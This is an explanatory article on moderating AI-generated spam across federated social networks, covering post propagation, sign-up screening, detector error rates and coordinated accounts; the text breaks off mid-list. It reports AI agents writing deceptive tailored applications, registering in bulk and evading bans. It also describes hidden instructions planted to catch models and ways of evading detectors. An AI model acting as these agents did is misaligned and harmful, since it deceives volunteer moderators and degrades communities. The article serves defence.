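# Moderating AI-generated content on federated networks that have no central authority

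## How a federated network carries a post, and who can stop it

A federated network is a social network made of independently run servers that exchange posts through a shared protocol. Each server has its own domain, users and rules. The person or group that runs it, the operator (often called an admin), decides how to moderate it. The best-known example is the fediverse, the servers that exchange posts through a protocol called ActivityPub. Many of them run Mastodon, a program for short posts. Others run Pleroma (also short posts), Lemmy (discussion forums) or PeerTube (video). *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025) listed 11,516 Mastodon servers with a total of 6.8 million registered users.

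An operator who wants to keep AI-generated spam off her server can control only some of its sources. She can reject suspicious applicants, but her users also read posts from thousands of other servers, where other people decide who may open an account. If one of those servers fills up with machine-written advertising or propaganda, the posts can reach hers. She can remove them from her own server, but no one can remove them from all the others. The Atlantic Council's *Collective Security in a Federated World* (2023) quotes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who says that content stays on the ActivityPub network as long as one operator somewhere is willing to host it.

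### The path of a post

Suppose Ana has an account on server A, and Ben, on server B, follows her. *ActivityPub* (Lemmer-Webber, Tallon and colleagues, 2018), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines how Ana's posts reach him.

Every account has an outbox for outgoing messages and an inbox for incoming ones. When Ana publishes a post, her app puts it in her outbox. Server A stores the post, gives it an identifier under A's domain and wraps it in a Create activity, a machine-readable message recording that Ana created the post. The message has address fields much like the "to" and "cc" lines of an email, which Ana has set to her followers and the public.

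Server A then identifies the recipients, looks up their inboxes and sends the message there. If forty of Ana's followers have accounts on B, A can send a single message to an inbox that B's users share. Server B should check that the message comes from Ana's account, for instance by verifying a cryptographic signature or by fetching the post from A using its identifier. According to Mastodon's documentation, a Mastodon server then saves the post in its own database.

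Ben now reads B's copy of the post. Other users of B can read it too, because the federated timeline, a feed open to all of them, shows posts from every account that somebody on B follows. The operator of B therefore has material on her own machine that none of her users wrote. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Common Abuses on Mastodon* raises this problem in connection with illegal images.

Ben now boosts the post, as reposting is called on the fediverse. B sends an Announce activity to the servers of Ben's followers, including server C, where nobody follows Ana. C fetches the post and stores a third copy. Each further boost can carry the post to servers that have had no contact with A.

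Spam can reach B even if nobody there follows the spammer. A sender can address a post to any account by name, as with email, and the standard also allows a server to push public posts to every shared inbox it knows of. The checks on arrival do not help much because they establish only which account sent the post, so a generated post from a genuine account on A passes them. In an earlier draft of the standard, W3C (2017) acknowledged that spam may be an especially serious problem in federated networks and that ActivityPub had no specific mechanism against it. It advised servers to run incoming posts through some kind of spam filter.

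### What a deletion can undo

Suppose the operator of A discovers that Ana is a spammer and deletes the post. Server A erases the original and sends a Delete activity to other servers. Under the standard, a receiving server "should" remove its copy, which is a strong recommendation, and "may" leave a marker called a tombstone in its place. Mastodon removes the copy, but Lemmer-Webber and colleagues added a warning that "there is nothing in the ActivityPub protocol that can enforce remote deletion".

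Copies survive for ordinary reasons. Sometimes the receiving software does not carry out the deletion request. In the bug report *hubzilla won't delete-activity-inbox on server 2 server communication (activitypub w3c compliment)*, a user describes deleting a post on Mastodon and finding it still online at a server running Hubzilla, another fediverse program. The request may also never arrive. In a developers' forum question, *Who should I send Delete activities to?*, SorteKanin gives the example of a follower who receives a post and then unfollows its author. If the author's server sends deletions only to current followers, that person's server never receives the request and keeps its copy. To reach every copy, A would have to keep a record of every server that ever received the post, including C, which got it through Ben's boost.

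The Social Web Foundation's *New Social Web Working Group at W3C* (2026) announced a group that aimed to release a backwards-compatible version of the standard in the third quarter of 2026. A version that must work with existing software cannot make a server delete a post against its operator's wishes, and probably no protocol could, because the copy is on a machine that somebody else owns.

Deletion at the source is still the most far-reaching step anyone in the fediverse can take, because servers running standard Mastodon automatically delete their copies. But it depends on the operator of A. If she is absent, indifferent or the spammer herself, every other operator has to deal with their own copy.

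### Who can do what

According to Mastodon's documentation, moderation is always local, so an operator who acts against a user of another server affects only her own server's copy of that user. In the table, "limiting" an account or a server means hiding it from people who do not already follow it, and "defederation" means one server's decision to exchange nothing more with another. Mastodon's menus call defederation "suspending a domain".

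| Who | What they can do | What stays out of their reach |
|---|---|---|
| User (Ben) | Mute or block an account; report it | What other people on the same server see |
| Receiving operator (server B) | Limit or suspend a remote account; refuse images and other files from a whole domain; limit the domain; defederate | The original post, and copies on other servers |
| Home operator (server A) | Freeze, limit or suspend the account; delete its posts | Copies on servers that miss or ignore the deletion; a new account elsewhere |
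| Mastodon's own organisation | Leave a server off its list of recommended servers | The server itself and its links to others |

A limit that B places on Ana has no effect on C. But when A suspends her, her profile, posts and followers disappear from public view at their source. She has 30 days to contest the decision before A permanently erases the data. Only the home operator can freeze an account, which leaves its content in place but stops its owner from using it.

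Even a personal block takes full effect only if the other server cooperates. When Ben blocks Ana, Mastodon sends A a signal to hide Ben's profile from her, but the documentation marks the result as "Not guaranteed". (Lemmer-Webber and colleagues advised servers not to deliver such notices at all.) Ben's server can also forward a report from him to A, in the server's name and with the offending posts attached, but A's moderators, often volunteers, decide what to do with it. Ben may have more success with his own server's operator. *Staying safe*, a guide for users of the Mastodon server ecoevo.social, invites them to ask for a ban on an entire domain.

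A determined spammer can stay on the network despite all this, because someone suspended by one operator can easily open an account elsewhere, as the Stanford Internet Observatory points out. Mastodon's founder has said that he controls nothing platform-wide. Gab, a social network known for far-right extremism, adopted Mastodon's software in 2019 and became its largest server. Many operators blocked it, but *Labour pains* (Spencer-Smith and Tomaz, 2025) explains that blocked content disappears only from the servers that block it and remains on the more permissive server.

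### The AT Protocol and Nostr

Bluesky looks much like Mastodon to its users but runs on the AT Protocol, which puts the controls in different places. A single Mastodon server stores its users' posts, collects posts from elsewhere and displays both. Abramov (2026), in *There Are No Instances in atproto*, compares the AT Protocol to blogs and feed readers, where one company may host a blog and another may show it to readers.

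*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) lists Bluesky's components. An account host, or Personal Data Server, keeps a user's posts, likes and other records. A relay gathers new records from all active hosts into a single public stream, the firehose. An indexing service called the App View reads that stream and supplies the results to the user's app. Labelers attach labels to posts or accounts, and users may choose whose labels to apply.

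This arrangement is meant to separate speech from reach, according to the AT Protocol's *Protocol Overview*. Hosting should be permissive, and the services built on top of it decide what gets an audience. A moderator can act at several points, with different results. A spammer dropped by his account host can move to a new host without the old one's help if he has a backup and holds the keys to his identity. A label affects only the people whose app applies it, although an app's makers can make a labeler mandatory. If the App View leaves the spammer out of its index, people who rely on that App View no longer see him, but his posts remain on his host, where another service could still pick them up.

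That comes closer to a network-wide ban the more people use the same App View, and most people on Bluesky have used the company's own. In *How decentralized is Bluesky really?*, Christine Lemmer-Webber, co-editor of ActivityPub, argued that the network was neither meaningfully decentralized nor federated, since no participant in a federation holds special power at the centre. An early analysis, *Bluesky, decentralisation, and the distribution of power*, reported that over 99% of people used only the company's infrastructure.

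The company's position has weakened since then, at least on paper. By mid-2025, *Bluesky Report* had described the first people to use the network with an independent host, relay, App View and app. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026) names two initiatives, Blacksky and Eurosky, that are working to let users carry on elsewhere if the company turns against them. In September 2026, Werdmuller's *The Public Ledger of Credentials directory is taking flight* reported that the directory the network uses to look up identities was passing to an independent organisation.

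Everyday use has moved more slowly. On 16 April 2026 an attack took Bluesky down for over 13 hours. *AppView-less Does Not Mean Decentralized* (Nighthaven, 2026) found that Leaflet, a publishing tool on the same protocol, kept working, but that RedDwarf, a client advertised as needing no App View, failed along with the official app. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) notes that the company also runs the official moderation service. A ban by Bluesky therefore comes much closer to removal from the network than a suspension by any Mastodon operator does, more because of where people have their accounts and which app they open than because of the protocol.

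Nostr, a third protocol, has no home servers. Users sign posts with their own keys and send them to several relays, so if one relay refuses a post, the others can still carry it. According to *Graffiti* (2025), moderation on Nostr resembles the AT Protocol's in that users opt in to labelling services of their choice.

### Generated, automated and unwanted posts

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that a generative model produced, even if a person later edited it. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts on its own, for example by opening accounts and sending email. Coordinated manipulation is a campaign in which many accounts under common control pose as independent sources. An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A spammer can run one on his own computer without an account that the developer could close.

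People who complain about "bots" and "AI spam" tend to conflate three separate facts about a post: that a model wrote it, that a program published it, and that people do not want it. A person may publish generated text that readers welcome, such as a question that a model translated into the server's language. A program may publish useful posts without using a generative model. Spencer-Smith and Tomaz mention a bot on some Mastodon servers that detects when an image lacks a description for people with visual impairments and suggests that the user post it again with one. People also wrote spam and abuse by hand long before language models existed.

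Automation is a normal part of these networks. Lemmer-Webber and colleagues counted bots among the users ActivityPub was meant to serve, Mastodon lets users declare an account a bot, and the AT Protocol's front page invites developers to build an agent that replies to users automatically. Bin Zia and colleagues collected 219,577 public posts from 50 Mastodon servers between March and June 2023 and found that 19.38% came from self-declared bots. Thirteen of the 50 servers had rules against bots, but bot posts appeared on all of them.

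The same data give a rough idea of how much automated posting is harmful. Perspective, an automated classifier for abusive language, rated 7.48% of all posts as harmful. Even if bots had written all of those, more than three fifths of the bots' posts would have been harmless by this measure. But Perspective picks up insults and threats and would pass a politely worded advertisement, so the share of bot posts that readers did not want may well have been higher. The figures also leave out bots whose owners did not declare them, and spammers have good reason not to declare theirs.

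Coordinated manipulation doesn't fit neatly into any of the three descriptions. According to the Atlantic Council, such campaigns can mix lies with true information, and defenders detect them mainly by looking at the accounts involved and how they behave. People can type every post by hand, and a moderator who reads the posts one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. A rule against generated text would miss a campaign written this way, even though it would catch the member who had a question translated.

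## Screening new accounts

Registration is the first point at which an operator can stop a spammer, and the only one before the spammer's posts are copied to other servers. Operators of those servers depend on her screening too, but they cannot see her list of applicants and may not know whether she requires applications. A spammer needs only one server where anyone can open an account in a minute, so careful screening by most operators protects the network poorly if a few do none. *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026), an advisory from Independent Federated Trust and Safety (IFTAS), a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, reports that a Russian state-sponsored network has been registering accounts on hosts that are open to anyone and may be unmonitored.

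### The February 2024 wave

Operators saw the effect of a few unguarded servers during a wave of spam in February 2024. Smith, who received some of the spam, describes it in *Spammy Saturday* (2024). On a Friday morning he began to get messages in Chinese about a hacking group. By Saturday the messages were about a particular group on the chat service Discord. The security writer Brian Krebs suggested that the sender might be trying to make people angry at that group. In a poll of roughly a thousand people, only 6% had received the spam, but those who did received a lot of it.

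Smith attributed the trouble to small servers that had few users and that nobody maintained. Maintaining a Mastodon server requires command-line work that can take a weekend when an update goes wrong, so volunteers put it off. Sign-up may then stay open long after the operator has stopped checking new accounts. The sender had little need for a language model to exploit this, because the messages were repetitive and nobody was reading applications. Smith quotes Kevin Beaumont, a cybersecurity specialist, who compared the fediverse to email in 1996, with no spam filtering.

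Other operators responded by blocking or muting the small servers, which also cut off the real people with accounts there. In *購読スパムとかフォローだけスパムとか*, the Japanese operator Spiegel (2026) dates a sharp rise in spam accounts on Mastodon to about the same year and says the usual stopgap is to approve each new account by hand.

### What an operator can ask of applicants

An operator can combine manual approval with other controls. All of these controls turn away some real people, and language models have weakened some much more than others.

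| Control | What it stops | What it costs real applicants | What language models have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sign-up with email confirmation | Mistyped addresses and the crudest scripts | Almost nothing | An agent can open an inbox and confirm the address itself |
| Written application | Bulk registration; people who ignore instructions | Some writing and a wait | A model can write a suitable text for every server |
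| Invitation from a member | Strangers | People who know no member cannot join | Little, unless a member invites a bot |
| Captcha, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs | Simple scripts | Some people with impaired sight or hearing cannot solve it | Models that interpret images and sound can solve many puzzles |
| Block on disposable email addresses | Accounts opened with throwaway inboxes | People who hide their main address for safety | Agents can get lasting inboxes of their own |
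| Rate limit, a cap on sign-ups from one internet address | Sudden bursts | People on a shared connection, such as a university's | Little directly, but agents that each open one account may never reach the cap |
| Fee | Accounts worth less to a spammer than the price | People with little money, no card or a reason to stay anonymous | Some agents control money |
| Proof of personhood, evidence that a distinct human being stands behind an account | Automated and repeated sign-ups | People who cannot safely reveal who they are | Generated voices and video can deceive a remote interviewer |

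Few people have measured how well these controls work, and one of the more detailed accounts comes from a self-described AI agent. In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, which contains two emails whose senders said they were autonomous AI agents. A reader wondered whether the senders were people pretending to be AI. Schneier thought it possible, though both emails read to him like AI. The figures in the emails are self-reported.

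The first sender had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 online. Captchas stopped it at four Mastodon servers and most Lemmy servers. It got an account on one large Lemmy server, but its post soon disappeared, and a note in the log recorded that the account was under seven days old. In twenty hours, it never reached an identity check on any site. It had little trouble with email, setting up an address without a phone number or a card and getting six of its seven messages through.

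If this is accurate, an ordinary puzzle still worked in 2026 against a program that could run its own mail server. The program had only a small rented machine, though, and a better-equipped agent might have got further. Captchas are also inaccessible to some people, which the operator may never notice. Mastodon had added one for new accounts shortly before the 2024 wave, and Smith reports that it was controversial for this reason.

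Operators learn less from confirming an email address than they used to. Y Combinator's *AgentMail* describes a company that sells inboxes for AI agents and lets a customer's program create them as needed. The founders had been building agents that use an inbox to authenticate with other services, and found that providers such as Gmail made this difficult. Blocking disposable addresses does not solve the problem, because an agent's inbox can be permanent and its owner may have a legitimate use for it.

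A fee does not require the operator to tell people from programs. The server CoSocial.ca charges $50 a year. The agent with $4.75 could not have joined, and a spammer who wanted 500 accounts would have to spend $25,000 on accounts that a moderator might suspend the same day. Paying $150 would hardly matter to a patient propagandist who needs only three accounts, though $50 might matter to a student.

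Language models have weakened invitations less than other screening methods, and some servers admit new members only by invitation. Spiegel, who runs a single-user server, has closed registration. That harms nobody there, but on a community server it would shut out people who want to join and do not yet know any members.

### Applications written to fit

Written applications used to protect small servers well because writing a convincing one took effort. Kyle Kingsbury helps run a Mastodon server for about six hundred queer people interested in leather and kink. He and his fellow moderators ask newcomers for a sentence or two about their connection to the scene. The question discourages people who wandered in by mistake, and answering it shows that an applicant is willing to read. It also kept out spammers, and in almost six years the moderators had seen only a handful of spam accounts. A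 spammer would have had to study the community and write a suitable answer, just to reach six hundred people with attentive moderators.

In July 2025 Kingsbury described an application from a user called mrfr that met the standard. It named particular interests, mentioned consent and used complete sentences. He noticed a slightly artificial tone, but he had read similar applications from real people, so he approved it. A few hours later the account posted an advertisement about graphene batteries with a link to a market research company.

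Accounts with the same name had applied to other servers. On a server with seven users, the applicant claimed to love experimental art and internet culture. On another, with a nihilist theme, the applicant wrote about irony and existential reflection, and the moderators rejected the application. Kingsbury suspected that the company or a contractor was using a language model to assess each server and write a matching application. He called the company to ask but had not heard back when he published his account.

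He had no proof that a model wrote the texts. He argued mainly from cost. Paying a person to research a server with seven users would make no sense, but a model can do the research for next to nothing, so a server's small size no longer protects it.

This campaign was careless. The accounts shared a name, linked to the same site and advertised openly, so moderators who shared information soon saw the connection. Kingsbury saw no reliable way to distinguish a more patient campaign's bots from members with unusual hobbies. He was inclined to think that servers like his would become impossible to run, perhaps within five or ten years.

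### The sign-up waves of 2026

A year later, operators were struggling with the number of sign-ups. On 30 August 2026, Szell (2026) reported that attempted sign-ups at datasci.social had risen by more than 1,000% in the past weeks, to over eleven times their earlier level, and blamed AI bots. He gave no absolute numbers, so a small server might have gone from three applicants a week to about thirty-five. He also did not explain how he knew that AI was involved.

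In September somebody began opening accounts in bulk in a campaign known to operators as Boom Protocol. IFTAS's *"Boom Protocol" Spam* (2026), a collection of operators' advice published on 11 September, warned that the attack had changed approach several times within days and quickly overcome each defence. The operator of hear-me.social first held suspicious applications for approval and rejected dozens by hand. An automatic block then stopped 59 attempts in about eight hours.

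IFTAS thought the attacker might be reading operators' public posts, so it asked operators to share specifics only in private groups and by email. Another operator announced a fix that took about two minutes to apply but would share it only with people who asked. Secrecy probably makes a defence last longer, but operators without contacts hear of it last, and some of them run the kind of neglected server that let in the spam of 2024.

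It is hard to judge how much a language model contributed to the campaign. IFTAS lists it on its front page as bulk account creation by generative-AI agents. But the defences that operators shared relied on patterns that an ordinary script could have produced, and a person who read the operators' posts could have made the changes by hand.

On 14 September Managing Barista and Janitor (2026), the moderator of The Wandering Shop, wrote that sign-up spam was afflicting other servers but that The Wandering Shop had avoided it by making newcomers "knock first". A week later the administrator of the Italian server mastodon.uno, posting as mastodon admin (2026), reported that some better-equipped Mastodon servers had withstood an attack by AI bots, while poliverso.org had gone offline several times. The trouble on poliverso.org had meanwhile spread to mastodon.uno, a stronger server, where users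 were complaining about messages that poliverso.org accounts kept passing on.

Bots can do damage without being approved for an account. Spiegel points out that their applications fill the queue, and someone has to find the genuine ones among them. Automated spam campaigns and generative-AI agents were moderators' main challenges in an IFTAS survey of over 400 servers, which Hof (2026) summarises in *Fediverse Report*. Volunteers do all the moderating at 58% of the servers with more than ten accounts.

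Mastodon's developers could help by changing the software, but in a notice that Spiegel quotes, the engineering team said the fixes it was considering would probably require deep changes to sign-up and might stop people from registering through existing apps.

### Agents that appeal, and rules for humans only

Some AI agents registered and then argued with the moderators who removed them. On 7 September, jaz (2026), who helps run the Welsh server toot.wales, described an agent that had appealed against its suspension. In its appeal, the agent listed the activities the server's policy prohibited, such as mirroring content and posting hashtags automatically, and said it had done none of them. It also emailed the server's help line.

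A model can write an appeal in seconds, but a volunteer needs much longer to read and answer it. Appeals exist to protect members from moderators' mistakes, so an operator who stops reading them to save time takes that protection away from human members too.

The toot.wales team decided to charge AI agents for its time, and on 16 September jaz announced fees of $100 for processing an account and $10 for each email. An agent called Arkady, which had signed up before reading the announcement, sent a polite email apologising and asking for its account to be deleted. It explained that it could not pay or name a human owner as the policy required. jaz considered that Arkady still owed $110 for the account and the email.

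Arkady's email shows that the fee can deter an agent that reads and follows the rules. Spammers are less likely to follow them. When datasci.social adopted the rule "Only human users", Szell remarked that the bots would not care. The large server mastodon.social also refuses generative-AI accounts. It suspended one agent even though the agent had declared itself a bot, and the agent reported that it still had accounts on seven other Mastodon servers. Such a rule still helps moderators, because they can remove an automated account without having to show that its posts are spam.

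It may also encourage concealment. The first sender in Schneier's post declared itself an AI in everything it posted, and complained that sites still turned it away just as they would a program that hid what it was. An operator who wants only human members intends to reject both. One who would accept a well-behaved bot has more reason to worry, because she loses the chance to know which accounts are automated. The toot.wales policy allows an agent to join if its owner comes forward and pays.

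A few operators exploit language models' readiness to follow instructions. The second email that Schneier published included a survey of 477 Lemmy servers, 257 of which required a written application. Eight of those 257 had added an instruction that a person would ignore but a language model might follow, revealing that the applicant used a model. The sender conceded that this catches only naive models.

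### Ways in that avoid registration

In October 2026, spam began to arrive from accounts created long before. IFTAS's *"share.google" Spam* (2026) described automated messages sent from hijacked accounts. Each message was addressed to 30 to 40 people and carried a link that reportedly led to malware. The operator of infosec.exchange believed the attacker was using stolen passwords, probably taken from infected computers. Within 48 hours, the operator had suspended hundreds of hijacked accounts, only two of which were on infosec.exchange.

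No application form could have stopped this, since the accounts belonged to real people. For the same reason, Hof reports, moderators at the server TechHub could not simply ban the accounts in bulk. The useful measures were ones that protect existing accounts, such as two-factor authentication and forced password resets for people who have been away for months. Spammers can also set up their own servers, as some did in March 2026, and approve their own accounts.

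### The arithmetic of a crowded queue

Even a good reviewer will let in many bots if enough of them apply. For example, a server might receive 200 applications, 190 from bots and 10 from humans, which is a base rate of 95% bots. If the moderator rejects 95% of the bots and 10% of the humans, she admits about 9.5 bots (5% of 190) and 9 humans (90% of 10), so just over half of her new members are bots.

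The table compares this with three other situations. All the figures are invented for illustration. The first row shows the situation before a supposed elevenfold rise in bot applications, roughly the increase at datasci.social, when only 17 bots applied alongside the same 10 people.

| Situation | Bots applying | Bots admitted | Humans admitted, of 10 | Bots among new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
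| Before the wave | 17 | 0.9 | 9 | 9% |
| During the wave, same moderator | 190 | 9.5 | 9 | 51% |
| Stricter moderator, who rejects 99% of bots and 40% of humans | 190 | 1.9 | 6 | 24% |
| Original moderator, after a captcha that stops 80% of bots | 190 | 1.9 | 9 | 17% |

The moderator judges applications as well during the wave as she did before it. Bots have gone from a minor nuisance to half the membership only because they now make up a larger share of applicants.

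Stricter judgement keeps out more bots, but it also turns away four of the ten real applicants. A captcha ahead of the application keeps out just as many bots in this example without turning away any humans, and it leaves the moderator 48 applications to read instead of 200. However, this comparison overstates the captcha's advantage because it relies on two doubtful assumptions: that every human can solve the puzzle, and that bots able to solve it write no better applications than the others.

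### What a wrong rejection costs

How much those four people lose depends on the server. Someone rejected from a general-interest server can join another and follow the same accounts from there. Someone rejected from Kingsbury's server could still read members' public posts from elsewhere, but would lose the company of people with the same interests and moderators who understand them, and there may be no similar server to join.

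A moderator who rejects every application that sounds artificial will turn away some legitimate applicants along with the bots. Some people use a model to translate or tidy up what they have written, and others write in a bland style.

Kingsbury considered requiring stronger proof of personhood, such as a face-to-face meeting with a moderator or cryptographic vouching by existing members. He objected that this would exclude some of the people who most need the server: those who are closeted, isolated or living under repression. Longer interviews would take time volunteers do not have, and he had heard from colleagues about job applicants who faked interviews with generated answers and altered video.

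It may be better for a small community to admit doubtful applicants and watch them, because wrongly admitting an account is easier to correct than wrongly rejecting a person. The mrfr account's behaviour exposed it within hours, and a moderator can suspend such an account as soon as that happens. A real person who is rejected will probably leave, and the moderator will never learn of the mistake. Some web forums have long kept newcomers in an introductory area until they have taken part for a while, which limits the harm from admitting the wrong account. But an account opened for coordinated manipulation may behave well for months, and by then moderators can judge it only by its posts and behaviour.

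## Detecting generated posts and coordinated accounts

A moderator who suspects an account can ask whether a model wrote its posts and whether it is part of a campaign. Answering one question does not answer the other, since members use models for harmless translations and people can run a campaign by hand.

Moderators can often act against coordinated accounts without knowing whether a model wrote their posts. Most rules against spam and deception apply to human and generated text alike, so thirty accounts posing as unrelated people break them even if a person typed every post. When the mrfr account advertised graphene batteries on Kyle Kingsbury's server, the spam was enough to justify removing it, without proof that a model had written its application. Whether a model wrote something matters mainly on servers that ban generated material or require members to label it. Signs of generated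 text can also give a moderator a reason to look at an account more closely, and a detector used for that purpose can be much less reliable than one used as proof.

### How detectors score a post

A text detector scores a piece of writing, and its user chooses the score above which the text counts as generated. Some detectors need no training on examples and instead use a language model to estimate how likely each word is given the words before it. Generated text tends to contain fewer unlikely words than human writing. Fast-DetectGPT, for instance, compares the likelihood of a text with that of variants in which some words differ. Binoculars compares two related models' estimates for the same text. Other detectors are classifiers, trained on labelled human and generated texts to tell them apart.

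Most image detectors are also classifiers. They pick up invisible traces that generation leaves in the pixels, such as regular patterns in the noise. Social networks often shrink and recompress uploaded pictures, which can erase these traces, and a classifier trained on one generator's pictures may miss those from a newer one. But a detector can be tried on any post, whereas a watermark or provenance record helps only if somebody added one.

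### What text detectors catch and miss

Detectors do best on long, unedited texts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and on unedited output from recent frontier models, and neither made a mistake. The sample is small, though. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would make no errors on 200 human texts about one time in seven. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the same two detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI", but errors became much more common when the researchers also counted the label "mixed".

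Free detectors that operators could run themselves vary more. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine, with each one's threshold set so that it flagged 1% of unaltered human texts. Binoculars caught 74% of generated texts, while two trained classifiers caught less than a quarter. The generated texts came from older models, so the figures may differ for current ones.

The standard limit for a Mastodon post is 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. Binoculars held steady, but RADAR, a trained classifier, wrongly flagged 61% of the human texts. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a detector calibrated for Reddit could not reliably recognise generated comments. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*,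 avoided the problem by scoring only texts of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left 9 million of the 38 million Reddit comments they had collected. The same rule would exclude nearly every post on a standard Mastodon server.

A spammer can also choose the model that detectors handle worst, including an open-weight one. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. They gave each model a profile of the user, and in some runs examples of the user's earlier conversations, and told it to reply where the user had replied, at about the same length. They also replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks, which can reveal that text was generated.

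The researchers measured detectors by the chance that a random generated post gets a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Existing detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70 on single posts. Binoculars scored 0.73 on posts by Gemma, the smaller model, but only 0.61 on posts by Qwen, which is about thirty times as large. A classifier that the team trained on its own imitations reached 0.97, but it scored only 0.71 on posts by real AI-powered Twitter bots, which it had not seen in training. An operator should expect a score closer to 0.71, since she won't have examples from the particular model and prompt that a spammer is using.

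Editing makes detection harder still. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), researchers had a model rewrite academic abstracts and then ran them through a humanizer, a program that rewords generated text so that it looks human. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer than 4% of the humanized abstracts. When a model had only polished an abstract written by people, Pangram flagged it in 64% to 80% of cases and GPTZero in 38% to 49%. These detectors may therefore miss a spammer who uses a humanizer and flag a member who has a model tidy up her English.

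Whether flagging that member is an error depends on the server's rule. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends building and testing each detector for one specific use, because finding any trace of AI requires different settings from finding mostly generated text. The paper also found high rates of false positives (human texts wrongly judged to be generated), even in methods trained to avoid them.

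Shill and Nandi also tried simpler alterations. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the share of generated texts that Binoculars detected from 74% to 30%. Inserting invisible characters between letters caused one older method to flag 98% of human texts as generated. Operators can remove these characters before scoring, which brought the false positive rate back to 1%, but they have no comparable way to reverse the synonym replacement.

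Detection errors also affect some groups more than others. Shill and Nandi cite earlier work in which detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of English essays by non-native writers. In other languages, detectors may miss most generated text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that Binoculars caught only 15% of the generated text in a test set that covered several languages besides English. About a quarter of the Mastodon posts that Bin Zia and colleagues collected were not in English.

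### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when few posts are generated. Suppose a server receives 10,000 posts a day and uses a detector that catches 95% of generated posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 2% of the posts are generated, the detector catches 190 of the 200 generated posts and also flags 98 of the 9,800 human posts, so 66% of its flags are right. If only 0.2% are generated, it catches 19 out of 20 but still flags about 100 human posts, so only 16% of its flags are right.

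If *p* is the share of posts that are generated (the base rate), *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of human posts it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The last two rows of the table set *s* to 32%, the share that Fast-DetectGPT caught at 50 words, instead of 95%.

| Posts that are generated | Share of them caught | Generated posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Flags that are right |
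|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| 0.2% | 95% | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 2% | 32% | 64 | 98 | 40% |
| 0.2% | 32% | 6 | 100 | 6% |

During the sign-up waves, so many bots applied that even if a moderator missed only a small share of them, those bots could make up half of her new members. Human posts usually far outnumber generated ones, so a detector that wrongly flags only a small share of human posts can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags.

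The operator also needs to know which row of the table applies to her server. La Cava and colleagues found little generated text on Reddit overall between 2022 and 2024, with large differences between communities. It peaked at 8.5% of the comments they scored in a forum for teenagers and never exceeded 1.3% in the main politics forum. They counted only the clearest cases, so the true shares were probably higher. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of all web pages contained generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. An operator can't infer much from either study about short posts on her own server.

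A moderator could try to estimate the share of posts that are generated from the number of flags. Suppose a detector flags 95% of generated posts and 1% of human-written ones. If it flags 288 of 10,000 posts, she subtracts the 1% false-positive rate from the 2.88% flagged and divides by 0.94, the difference between the detector's two rates, which gives 2%. This estimate is unreliable when generated posts are rare. With 119 flags, the same calculation gives 0.2%, but if the detector's real false-positive rate were 1.2%, there might be no generated posts at all.

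Visokay and colleagues estimated detector error rates separately for different languages, text lengths and kinds of website, using pages from before 2022 as examples of almost purely human writing. An operator whose server predates 2022 could similarly test a detector on her own members' posts from before that year. If the detector flags 3% of them, its false positive rate on those posts is about 3%, a figure that a vendor's benchmark could not have given her.

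The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after a post is flagged. A moderator looking for a spam campaign might be willing to read 119 flagged posts to find the 19 that were generated, but a program that deleted all 119 would remove about a hundred posts by real people every day.

### From single posts to accounts

Judging an account by many posts is far more reliable than judging it by one. Suppose a moderator runs a detector on an account's last 20 posts and investigates the account when the detector flags at least three. Even a detector that catches only 32% of generated posts would flag three or more from a fully automated account about 98% of the time. If it wrongly flags 1% of human posts, the moderator would investigate about one human account in a thousand.

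The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they are not. A detector that mistakes one person's plain, formal style for a model's will probably do so repeatedly. Still, the gain appears in real data. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of each Twitter account's posts, their best classifier went from 0.72 on single posts to 0.99 on accounts. With just 20 posts per account, it reached about 0.97. These bots were easy to detect, however. They were found for the dataset because their own messages revealed that they were bots, and they ran on older models that wrote worse text than current ones.

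Moderators can also look at what accounts do. Accounts under common control may post within seconds of each other or at suspiciously regular intervals. They may publish the same text, link to the same site, follow the same people, or follow hundreds of strangers within an hour of being created. User reports are another signal, and they also draw attention to accounts that only follow people, which text detectors can't flag because the accounts post nothing.

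All of these patterns can have innocent explanations. A weather bot posts on the hour, campaigners paste the same appeal, and people who move together from another network follow each other at once. Duplicated text has also become a less reliable sign of coordination, since a model can word each message differently, and the messages may then share only a link or a product. The older methods rely mostly on account details and connections. Trokhymovych and colleagues consider them ineffective against sophisticated AI-powered bots, but expect that combining them with text scores would work better than using either alone.

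### The chaos.social script

A crude campaign can be stopped with much less. chaos.social's *Automated spam moderation* describes a script that the operators of this Mastodon server had in use in 2025. They usually looked at their moderation queue once or twice a day, and in between, a spam wave could put hundreds of posts in front of their members. The script works roughly as follows:

1. People who receive spam report the account and select "spam" as the reason.
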